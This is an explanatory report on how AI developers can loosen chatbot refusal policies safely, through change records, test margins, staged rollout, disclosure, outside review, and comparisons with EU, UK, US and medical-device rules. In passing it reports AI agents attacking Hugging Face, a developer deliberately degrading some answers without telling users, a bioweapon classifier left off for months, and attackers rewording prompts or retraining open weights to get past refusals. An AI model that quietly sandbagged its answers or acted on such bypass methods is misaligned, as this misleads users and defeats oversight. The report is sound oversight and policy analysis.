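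The developer should investigate a weak sign of harm before reversing the change, especially if the possible harm is mild. The longer people have relied on the change, the stronger the case for reversing only part of it or giving several weeks' notice. If the possible harm is severe, neither weak evidence nor people's reliance on the change is a good reason to delay.

The developer can also make a reversal less abrupt by telling users that the chatbot has temporarily stopped answering certain questions and where else they can get help, such as from a pharmacist or a poison centre. It should keep any improvements in how the model responds to distress, so that people in crisis still get a careful conversation rather than a bare refusal.

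### Why released weights cannot be recalled

All these methods assume that the developer runs the model on its own computers. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, for anyone to download. The developer can later withdraw the official copy or publish a stricter one, but existing copies keep working. It also can't edit the system prompts that other people use, add a classifier to their products or see their conversations. Marketing AI Institute reports that Paul Roetzer said of the GPT-4o episode that OpenAI could not have rolled the update back if the model had been open.

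Determined attackers can often train the refusals out of a downloaded model, so a looser default may change little for them. The change matters more for ordinary users of apps built on the model, including people in crisis, because an app's maker may have kept the default behaviour and added no safeguards.

A developer that wants to loosen the refusal policy of an open model should first offer the new version only through its own service, where it can still reverse the change. It can publish the weights once it has monitored that version long enough to detect the harms it is worried about. Other companies will run the published model without the developer's classifiers or crisis handling, so the developer should also test the model without these safeguards before publishing.

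## What should be written down, and what published?

To reverse a change, or judge later whether it was a good one, a developer has to know exactly what it changed and why. It therefore needs a dated change record, which staff open before testing begins and add to until someone has reviewed the results. The public needs less detail, but more than developers have usually published.

### The change record

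This is a short record for the medicine example, with invented figures and dates.

| Entry | Change to overdose questions |
|---|---|
| Reason | The model refuses 60% of these questions, most of them from parents, carers, students and patients |
| Old rule | Decline questions about harmful amounts of a medicine and give the number of a poison centre |
| New rule | Answer them, but if the conversation shows signs of crisis, withhold amounts and offer a crisis line |
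| Newly allowed requests | Up to 9,800 more answers a week to people not in crisis, a quarter of them about dangerous amounts |
| Foreseen harm | About 40 more answers a week to people in crisis whom the software misses (a rough estimate) |
| Margin, fixed on 2 March | At most 1 point more failures on crisis prompts, at the upper end of the 95% interval |
| Results | First version: up 1.25 points (0.3 to 2.2), failed. Second version, on 5,000 new prompts: down 0.1 points (−0.7 to 0.5), passed |
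| Dissent | A clinical adviser wanted dangerous amounts left out, because simulated users hide distress less well than real people. Reply: slower stages for those questions |
| Decision | Release, by the safety lead, on 11 May |
| Stages for dangerous amounts | Hidden run for eight weeks, 1% of users for three days, 10% for five weeks, then everyone |
| Rollback criteria | One credible report of death or serious injury; cumulative alarm at 8; refusals still above 40% after four weeks |
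| Review | 11 November, or when a new model replaces this one, if sooner |

The record has to give the rules word for word, because testers can't turn "be more helpful about medicines" into prompts with right and wrong answers, and nobody can restore a rule from a summary of it.

Staff should be able to add entries to the record but not change old ones. In the example, the first version failed, and a record with only the second result would leave that out. If a company tested five versions on fresh prompts, and each was worse than the old model by exactly the margin, the chance of at least one passing would be 1 − 0.975⁵, or about 12%, compared with 2.5% for a single version.

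A fixed entry also shows whether anyone changed the margin after the results came in. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi expects AI companies to modify or work around a risk threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. thezvi accepts that developers must sometimes relax their rules, because otherwise they could never commit to strict ones, but wants a much higher bar for relaxing them while a decision is pending.

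A company should record objections together with its replies. If an objector turns out to be right, the company can then see why the warning didn't change the decision. OpenAI's wellbeing council unanimously opposed the adult mode, and the public learned this from a newspaper.

Company lawyers may prefer a less detailed record, because a court could order the company to hand it over. A family suing over a death would quote the estimate of 40 answers a week. But a developer with no record would have to explain why it never made the estimate, and couldn't show that it had rejected a version that failed.

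### What each public document can carry

Release notes for users should appear on the day of the change and explain in plain words what the model will now answer, for whom and in which products. Without dates, outsiders struggle to follow how a model's behavior changes. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback the day after Fable 5's launch, but that the model answered it normally by the time the article came out.

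Developers can publish the evidence in a system card, but recent cards have each included only part of it. For GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI disclosed the worse safety scores and the date of the tested version, but did not list the newly allowed requests or give a margin. For the Fable 5 biology change, Anthropic listed the newly allowed requests but gave no miss rate. If a developer published both the newly allowed requests and the safety results for the same change, outsiders could weigh the benefit against the risk.

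System cards also change after publication, so they need a dated list of corrections. Anthropic keeps one for Fable 5. On 25 June 2026, it corrected the summary's description of alignment risk from "low" to "very low", to match the body of the card. Anyone who read only the summary in the first two weeks would have seen the wrong rating.

The third public document is the behaviour policy. OpenAI publishes dated versions of its policy, the Model Spec, so anyone can compare the wording before and after a change. That comparison matters in Raine v. OpenAI, a lawsuit brought in California in August 2025 by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April. They allege in their amended complaint that OpenAI weakened its self-harm rules twice. They allege that ChatGPT originally had to refuse conversations about self-harm, that OpenAI told it in May 2024 to stay in them,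 and that OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off the list of forbidden content in February 2025. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied responsibility for the death, arguing that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's terms of use.

Dated policies can help show what the wording was, but not why the company changed it, what harm it foresaw, or how much the model's answers changed as a result. Answering those questions requires the internal record and test results for the old and new versions.

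### Fable 5's hidden safeguards

A developer can publish a rule and still hide each use of it. From Fable 5's launch in June 2026, users could see when its security and biology fallbacks were applied, but not when it limited its help on some requests about building the most advanced AI models. For those requests, it gave answers that Anthropic had deliberately made less useful. The system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, listed the possible methods: altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activity, or applying a small amount of extra training. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

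The disclosure was on page 13 of a 319-page document, and readers found it within hours. Goldman (2026) reports the reaction in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called the policy appalling. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that this "secret sabotage" lent weight to the claim that AI safety was hype to justify monopolies. Some critics also feared that academic researchers unaware of the limits would publish false measurements of the model's abilities.

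Anthropic backed down the next day and apologised. It explained, in words reproduced by Willison (2026), that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it and it has to be robust, while a hidden one could be narrower and ready sooner, with very few false positives. Flagged requests now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice each time, and companies that build on the model get a reason for the refusal.

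Telling users when a request has been blocked can help attackers probe a classifier. Suppose each rewording of a forbidden request has an independent 2% chance of getting past it. An attacker who learns of every block and tries 50 wordings has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of at least one success. If blocks are hidden, the attacker may not know which answer to trust.

But honest users don't know that a safeguard has acted either, and this seems the weightier objection. They may act on a bad answer, and they can't complain about a mistaken block they never noticed, so the developer loses one of its main sources of evidence on over-refusal. The developer can deal with probing in other ways, such as watching for accounts that repeatedly reword the same request. Visibility did have a drawback, since Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new safeguards. Even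 so, developers should always tell users when a safeguard has acted, though they needn't say what triggered it.

Anthropic's list of corrections records the switch, but the new description replaced the old one in the card. The original paragraph can still be found in quotations, including one by Willison (2026). If every dated version stayed online, readers would not have to look for the old text elsewhere.

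### A safeguard that was off for 11 months

A policy can also become looser without anyone deciding to loosen it. Anthropic disclosed in its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not been running on conversations with contractors. Constantin (2026) gives the details in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. From May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these classifiers, until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors had no screening that could stop even someone seeking to make an already known weapon.

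The cause was a setting meant for internal use that switched off both the blocking and the logging, so no reviewer saw the conversations that should have raised an alarm. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message sent by a person during those months. The search marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had written 757 of them, 378 came from deliberate attack exercises, and 62 remained.

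That is fairly reassuring, although we can't tell how much a language model's search missed. Anthropic also conceded that a would-be attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors. The February risk report came out while the classifiers were off, and Constantin writes that Anthropic has now downgraded the safety assessment it gave itself then. Anthropic worried most that there might be similar gaps elsewhere, and thezvi thinks that was the right thing to worry about most.

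Gaps like this last because nothing seems to be broken. People complain within hours when a classifier blocks too much, but the contractors had no reason to complain about one that never fired. Every exemption from a safeguard therefore needs a named person responsible for it and an expiry date, on which the safeguard resumes unless that person renews the exemption.

A 90-day limit would have forced a decision after roughly 36 million exchanges instead of 133 million, assuming steady traffic. An expiry date alone isn't enough, because a busy owner may renew the exemption without reviewing it. To renew, the owner should have to report how many people the exemption covers and why each group still needs it. Such a report would have made it hard to overlook that an internal setting covered 50,000 people.

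Blocking and logging should also have separate switches, so that conversations exempt from blocking are still logged. Each week, the developer can send a known forbidden request through every route to the model to check that the classifier triggers wherever it should.

Loosening a refusal policy creates many exemptions of this kind, for staff accounts, test groups and verified customers. An engineer may add one to get a test running and then move to another team. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes work to stop employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker protections. The company has also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced security safeguards to commit to best practices.

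### What to keep back

Attackers read system cards too, so a developer can't publish everything. But keeping details secret does little good for requests the new policy permits, because anyone can discover what is permitted by asking the model. Secrecy matters more for requests that remain forbidden.

The developer can safely publish the rules, the newly allowed requests, the margin, and both error rates with the number of prompts used to measure them. An overall miss rate of 5% may encourage an attacker, but it doesn't tell them what to write. The test prompts, the classifier's threshold and the wordings that got through should stay private because they would help an attacker write a prompt that works. In the medicine example, the developer should also withhold the exact signs that trigger crisis handling, since a person determined to get a dose from the model could avoid them.

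It is harder to decide whether to publish results for each language. If the safeguards are much weaker in one language, its speakers have a strong claim to know, but attackers could use the same results to find the weakness. The developer could give the full breakdown to an outside assessor at once and publish it after fixing the fault, by a deadline agreed in advance to prevent delays in the repair.

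Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* gives two reasons for redacting passages: publishing them would increase the risk of misuse, or would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. The second reason is broad enough that a company could use it to hide an embarrassing test result. Anthropic showed the full text to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and asked it to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. This kind of outside review is a useful check and requires little from the developer.

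### What outside assessors can add

Assessors can also disagree with the developer in public. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's February 2026 argument that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. Anthropic shared unpublished material for the review, and METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim.

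The value of such a review depends on its terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it or removed any part. It removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Still, veto power weakens even published reviews, because readers can't know whether a harsher one was suppressed. In October, Anthropic announced better terms for six METR staff, who get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto them.

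Much of this access depends on the developer's goodwill. In the summer of 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI announced changes after its own investigation, then let outside researchers see information about the incident. Newton (2026) points out in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* that OpenAI was not required to make so much detail public. A company with something worse to hide may disclose less.

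For a looser refusal policy, an assessor could do a few specific jobs in a week or two:

- confirm from the dated entries that the developer fixed its margin before seeing the results
- re-grade a random sample of answers from both versions
- compare the public summary with the full record, including the dissent
- go through the list of exemptions and their expiry dates

The last job needs access to the running system, because an assessor who reads only the developer's report will miss whatever the developer missed. Even careful reading in February would not have revealed that contractors' conversations were bypassing the classifiers. The assessor should be free to choose any route to the model, including those for staff and contractors, and send a forbidden request through it.

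## What does the law require before such a change?

Most of the testing, monitoring and record-keeping described so far is voluntary. The EU, UK, California and New York laws discussed here require a company to assess or report risks when it changes an AI service or model by more than a certain amount, but they do not mention refusal policies. Whether loosening a refusal policy triggers such a duty depends on which services and harms the law covers, and on how regulators interpret words such as "critical", "significant" and "substantially".

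### Article 34 of the Digital Services Act

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) puts its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU). Under Article 34, these services must assess the "systemic risks" they create, both at least once a year and before "deploying functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks.

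Systemic risks include the spread of illegal content, harm to children and serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being, so dangerous answers about suicide are among the risks the Act addresses. The assessment must consider how severe and how probable each risk is, and how the company's moderation systems and its enforcement of its own terms affect that risk. The company must keep the supporting documents for at least three years. The Act does not define "functionalities" or "critical impact".

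### The Grok case

The Commission is now applying this duty to Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could get Grok to alter photos of real people with a short text prompt. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes users editing images of children to undress them, put them in sexualised positions and sometimes show them being physically hurt.

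The best-known estimate of the scale comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok had posted on X over 11 days, and found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children. Scaled up, that gives

101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000 images.

Vergnolle gives 23,000 as a minimum, but sampling error alone leaves a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. The group estimated about 3 million sexualised images in total, mostly of adults. It did not look at the prompts, so its figures do not separate edits of real people's photos from invented scenes. The New York Times used a narrower definition and estimated that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

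X first limited the tool to paying subscribers. In mid-January 2026, under pressure from European regulators, it announced measures to stop Grok from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothes. A Commission official, quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X*, replied that X still lacked effective measures to reduce the risk. Later reports support this. According to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and a US politician on Grok's website in June, and guides to bypassing the restrictions were circulating publicly.

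The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X on 26 January 2026. Its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists two duties that X may have broken. One is to assess and reduce the systemic risks of putting Grok into X. The other is to do a separate risk assessment of Grok's functions before deploying them and send it to the Commission. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

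X's annual risk reports are unlikely to help its case. Vergnolle examined the three that X has published and found no mention of Grok as a risk. In one, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still classified its spread as low risk. Vergnolle also rejects the possible defence that Grok is a separate service, finding that each of its three variants is either part of X or a "related system", which Article 34 also covers.

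The case was still undecided in early December 2026. The Act sets no deadline, but the Commission's case against the shopping platform Temu suggests how long a decision might take. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that the Commission opened that case in October 2024, published preliminary findings nine months later and fined Temu €200 million in May 2026. At the same speed, a decision on Grok would come around August 2027, more than a year and a half after the images spread. Canada's privacy commissioner, using a different law, was faster and reached a finding in June, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026).

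The proceedings are more about a new function that X launched with few restrictions than about an old rule that it relaxed, so they are an imperfect guide to how the Commission would treat a looser refusal policy. But one argument against X also applies to loosening a policy. MediaLaws' *The Commission Moves on Grok* argues that the decisive issue is whether X could have foreseen the harm, and notes that non-consensual pornography was already a well-known risk of image generators. A developer that removes a refusal would find it even harder to call the resulting harm unforeseeable, because the refusal was there to prevent it.

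### ChatGPT's designation

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI has four months to comply, which means "by January 2027" according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* and by the end of December according to PPC Land. OpenAI therefore did not have to make an Article 34 assessment before it released GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, but it may have to before a similar release in 2027.

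Lawyers disagree about how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. OpenAI declared 159.1 million monthly EU users of the search function, but many conversations never search the web. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that the Commission's decision calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and does not separate its functions. They see a case for treating the chat function as a related system. That seems right for refusals at least, if ChatGPT applies the same model and refusal policy whether or not it has searched the web.

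It is less clear whether a change to those refusals is a new functionality. OpenAI could argue that the chatbot still answers questions as it did before and that only a setting has changed. This argument is plausible for a small correction to over-refusal but weak for the planned adult mode, because that mode would have given users a kind of content that ChatGPT had refused to write. It also depended on an age check that had misclassified about 12% of minors.

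Suppose the chatbot in the medicine example were a designated service. The looser policy would add 10,000 answers a week, or 0.05% of all conversations. That share is small, but under Article 34 the company must also consider severity, and about 200 of those answers would go to people who may be thinking of harming themselves. If crisis handling stayed in place, the number would fall to about 40, and the company could reasonably conclude that the impact was not critical. Without crisis handling, it would be safer to assume that the duty applies. Either way, the next annual assessment would have to cover the change.

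*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 3 December 2026) suggests what regulators expect an assessment to contain. The Commission objected that Meta had not properly assessed the severity and likelihood of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, or examined specific tactics that scammers use repeatedly. Meta can still contest these findings. If the Commission applied the same standard to the medicine example, a general statement that self-harm risks were low would not be enough. The company would have to examine known problems, such as users who hide their distress or reword a refused question.

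### The UK's "significant change"

Under the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, a service must do a further risk assessment before making any significant change to its design or operation. Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* places this duty in sections 9 and 10, which cover illegal content on services where users share material with each other. Other sections impose similar duties for search services and for risks to children. The illegal-content assessments have been compulsory since March 2025 and the children's assessments since July 2025.

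The Act does not define "significant", but under guidance from the regulator, Ofcom, a change is likely to be significant if, for example, it affects a vulnerable group or makes existing safety measures less effective. The medicine change would do both, since it affects people in crisis and loosens a safeguard. On the wording alone, the UK threshold is easier to meet than the EU's "critical impact".

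The Act may not apply to the chatbot at all. Ofcom (2026) said in February that a chatbot falls outside the Act if its users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. Even when a chatbot is covered, the Act generally does not regulate text the chatbot writes in a private conversation without searching. An answer about overdoses could therefore be covered if the chatbot searched for it, but not if the model gave the same answer from its training.

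Facts about a dangerous dose are not usually illegal, so an assessment limited to illegal content might find little risk. The duties towards children also cover content that gives instructions for suicide or self-harm, even if it is legal. If the medicine chatbot searches the web and children are likely to use it, the company should assess the change under those duties before release.

The Grok case has exposed a gap in the UK's Online Safety Act. On 12 January 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into X, partly to determine whether the company had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes. But Ofcom said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone version of Grok, because the Act does not generally cover images that a chatbot creates without searching the internet.

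By October, Ofcom had narrowed its investigation of X to illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that it set aside the duties towards children after X fixed a fault that had let some unverified accounts see pornography. Ofcom has made no finding on either illegal content or the duties towards children. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of X's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Reuters had got Grok to produce sexualised images of people even after telling it that they had not consented.

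The government can now close the gap. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains that the new law lets ministers make regulations to reduce the risks of illegal AI-generated content. In December, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) announced a seven-week consultation on extending the illegal-content duties to more chatbots. This extension would still not cover most answers about medicines, because they are legal.

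### The EU code of practice

A second set of EU rules applies to the model rather than the service. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on changing a model.

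Before putting a model on the EU market, a developer must give the regulator a report explaining why the risks are acceptable. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been "materially undermined". One example in the code is a material change in the model's capabilities or tendencies through further training. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must complete the update and a full risk assessment before users get the changed model.

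This is the closest match to a loosened refusal policy in these laws, because it covers deliberate changes and sets a clear deadline. However, "systemic risk" has a narrower meaning here than in the Digital Services Act. The code requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large numbers of people. Developers must also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to public health. The medicine change probably would not qualify, because it might endanger individual users but would hardly undermine a developer's case on weapons or cyberattacks.

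Anthropic's biology change to Fable 5 comes closer to the threshold. A developer that relies on a classifier to keep weapons risk acceptable has to ask whether the risk is still acceptable after loosening it. Allowing questions about lab results and school biology does not necessarily make the risk unacceptable. But the answer depends on how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses, which Anthropic did not publish. The company may have given the regulator more information than it gave the public.

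### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. They must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report, which can be a system card, must include the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

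California's SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". It requires large developers to explain, in a published safety framework, how they decide whether a modification is big enough to need a new report. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but a developer that sets a high threshold will have few modifications to report. New York amended its RAISE Act to follow SB 53 closely, including the test of substantial modification. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

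The medicine change would probably not trigger a report under either law. Loosening the policy by editing the system prompt or raising a classifier's threshold would not modify the model. Retraining would, but the company could reasonably say that a change affecting one conversation in 2,000 was not substantial. Even if it published a report, the required risk summary would leave out the main danger. Both laws define catastrophic risk by the harm from a single incident, so forty risky answers a week to forty different people would not count. California's definition covers only incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, through causes such as weapons or an AI system that escapes control.

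California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. Operators must meet this requirement before and after changing a refusal policy, but the law does not require a new assessment when they loosen it.

### Would clearer thresholds help?

What the law requires can depend on how the developer makes the change as well as on the danger to users. The table shows what each law would likely require in the medicine example, assuming that the chatbot is large enough for the law to apply and keeps its crisis handling.

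| Law | Threshold words | Deadline | Changed through the system prompt | Changed through retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | "critical impact" | Before deployment | Probably not triggered | Probably not triggered |
| UK Online Safety Act | "significant change" | Before the change | Triggered if the service is covered | Triggered if the service is covered |
| EU code of practice | "materially undermined" | Before users get the change | Unlikely | Unlikely |
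| SB 53 and RAISE | "substantially modified" | On or before deployment | Not triggered | Depends on the developer's framework |

The argument for clearer thresholds is that vague ones let the company decide first whether a change needs an assessment. X published three risk reports without mentioning Grok, and nobody has yet settled whether it was entitled to leave Grok out. With clear wording, X would have known what to do before the launch, and the Commission would have had a simpler case to prove. Clear wording would also help careful developers, who might otherwise assess a change thoroughly while a competitor calls the same change insignificant. MediaLaws suggests that the Commission could use the Grok decision to establish that building generative AI into a platform's core functions always requires a new assessment.

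The first objection to a clear threshold is that a numerical one, the most obvious kind, can miss a change or be evaded. If the law required an assessment only for changes affecting at least 1% of conversations, the medicine change would be 20 times too small. A threshold of 100 more answers a week to people in crisis would cover the unprotected version, which adds 200. But the developer could avoid the assessment by splitting the change into three parts of about 67 answers each and releasing them a month apart, unless the law added the parts together.

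More rules can also delay changes that make users safer. OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt late on a Sunday to reduce its flattery, and a compulsory assessment would have kept the more flattering version running for longer. Lauro Fava, a technology lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, argues that rules tailored to chatbots would complicate a UK law that is already too prescriptive. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs new provisions when it has not yet vigorously enforced its existing ones.

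These objections are strong against a numerical threshold but weaker against one based on the subject and direction of a change. A regulator could list a few subjects, such as self-harm, sexual content and weapons, and require a short assessment before a developer deliberately loosens the policy on any of them, whether through a prompt, a classifier or retraining. Tightening the policy would need no prior assessment. Developers could agree routine changes with the regulator in advance, as medical-device law already allows in some cases. Assessing small loosenings would still take some time, but a developer following the methods described earlier would already have most of the evidence.

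The Commission and Ofcom could clarify much of this in guidance, without new legislation. In California and New York, developers could write the same rule into their frameworks. Until then, a developer that decides a loosening is not "critical" or "significant" should record its reasons before release, because a regulator may ask for them a year later.

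## How do regulated industries handle comparable changes?

Several regulated industries already have procedures for changing a product that people are using. The table compares four of them.

| | What counts as a change | Who reviews it | Main evidence | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI medical devices (US) | One that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | The regulator, sometimes in advance | Tests with pass marks set beforehand | The regulator asks whether the maker has a plan |
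| Clozapine, a drug (US) | Ending a blood-test reporting programme | The regulator and outside advisers | 20 years of patient data | No stated trigger |
| Bank models (US) | A new model, a revision or a new use | Experts independent of the model's developers | Validation and comparison with real outcomes | Adjust, restrict or rebuild the model |
| Vehicle software (UN) | Any software update | The maker, under a system that an authority has certified | Records of versions and affected approvals | Restore the old software if an update fails |

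The device rules contain the most complete procedure for an AI developer to copy. The clozapine decision is the only one of the four that loosened a safety restriction.

### Approving changes in advance

In the US, a manufacturer generally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it changes a medical device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is slow for software that improves with retraining, so since the end of 2022, US law has let manufacturers include a predetermined change control plan in a device's submission. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission.

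The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain. The FDA reissued this guidance in August 2025, and Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, describe the same three parts:

- The **description of modifications** lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.
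- The **modification protocol** explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes the pass marks.
- The **impact assessment** covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples closely resembles a refusal policy. Software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and the manufacturer wants fewer false alarms. A false alarm is like an over-refusal, and a missed emergency is like harmful compliance. Under the plan, the retrained software must significantly reduce false alarms while keeping its sensitivity to real emergencies within a non-inferiority margin of the original device's. For its biology change to Fable 5, Anthropic published a figure for the reduction in over-refusals but none for any change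 in harmful compliance.

The FDA's examples also show where a plan stops applying.

| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity inside the margin | Claiming to predict instability before it starts |
| Skin lesion software for clinicians | Running on more phones whose cameras meet the specification | A version for patients to use themselves |
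| Ventilator software | Better settings for one group of patients, tested as planned | The same improvement, tested against a different reference standard |

In the ventilator example, the plan covered the change, but the manufacturer did not follow its own protocol. An AI company would be doing the same if it switched graders partway through testing.

If a change fails its tests, the manufacturer has to record the failure and leave the device unchanged. It may test again only if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. This exception is sensible when, for example, a data file was corrupted, but it also gives the manufacturer a reason to look for excuses. A manufacturer that departs from its plan generally breaks the law, and the FDA can seek to have the device seized. The guidance is much weaker on reversing updates. Rollback appears only in a long list of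 questions for manufacturers to consider, which includes whether they will have criteria or a plan for it.

Manufacturers have used such plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity and specificity on patients whose data were not used in training. The protocol also required a check that the new version performed no worse than the previous one for particular groups of patients.

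### A plan for the medicine example

No regulator authorises such plans for general chatbots, but a developer could write one and have its safety lead and an outside assessor approve it. The plan would cover a series of changes, unlike the change record described earlier, which covers one. A plan for the medicine example might contain the following, again with invented figures.

| Part | What the plan would say |
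|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Reduce refusals of permitted questions about medicine safety from 60% to 10%, in up to three steps within a year. Keep crisis handling and the stricter rules for suspected minors |
| Protocol: data | For each step, write 5,000 new crisis prompts in all major languages, and keep them from the people training the model |
| Protocol: retraining | Change only answers about medicines. Leave the software that detects a crisis as it is |
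| Protocol: tests | Failures on crisis prompts may rise by at most 1 point from the version before the first step, at the upper end of the 95% interval. Refusals of permitted questions must fall significantly |
| Protocol: updates | Release each step in stages, with a dated note to users and written rollback criteria |
| Impact assessment | Up to 9,800 more answers a week to people not in crisis, and about 40 more to people in crisis whom the software misses. Estimate each step's effect on related subjects, such as alcohol and self-harm, and the effect of all three together |

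The developer could then release a version that refused 40% of permitted questions, and later one that refused 25%, without asking for approval each time. It would need new approval to answer questions about illegal drugs, include teenagers' accounts, remove the crisis handling, or change the margin or the grader.

The choice of baseline matters in a plan with several steps. Suppose each step raises the failure rate by 0.3 points, and the 95% interval extends 0.6 points on either side. Each step passes when compared with the version just before it, with an upper limit of 0.9 points, but the second step is 0.6 points worse than the original, with an upper limit of 1.2, and fails that comparison. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the previous version and the original.

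The FDA also recommends that public documents summarise the planned changes, the tests and the required performance. An AI developer that did this would tell users its margin before it had any results, making the margin hard to change quietly.

### Ending the clozapine programme

Clozapine is an antipsychotic for people with severe schizophrenia who still have symptoms on other medicines, and for people with schizophrenia who are at risk of suicide. It can cause severe neutropenia, a shortage of white blood cells that can lead to fatal infections. Until 2025, doctors, pharmacies and patients in the US had to enrol in a programme that the FDA approved in 2015 (Healio, 2024), and pharmacies could not dispense the drug without a reported blood test.

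The programme made the drug harder to get, as patients and carers told the FDA at a public hearing. According to MedPath, experts worried that administrative obstacles interrupted treatment, which could lead to relapse or death. They also thought the focus on blood counts drew attention away from other side effects, including constipation, which may kill more patients.

The FDA (2025) re-evaluated the programme by asking whether the risk had changed since the agency approved the drug in 1989, whether health professionals now knew more about it, and how often they actually checked patients' blood. It reviewed published research and reports of side effects, and worked with a Boston hospital and the Department of Veterans Affairs on studies of patient records.

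Worst Pills, Best Pills gives a result from the Veterans Affairs study. Among 6,488 outpatients, there were 9.6 cases of severe neutropenia per 1,000 patient-years by the third month. The article describes this as slightly less than 1%, but that is a yearly rate. Over three months it comes to

9.6 ÷ 1,000 × 0.25 = 2.4 cases per 1,000 patients,

or about 16 people if all 6,488 took the drug for that long.

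The FDA found that clozapine's risk is highest in the first months and never reaches zero, but that doctors now understand it much better than they did in 1989. How often doctors check patients' blood matters most once the checks are no longer compulsory, but the FDA's announcement includes no figure for this. The agency's outside advisers did see the data from the studies.

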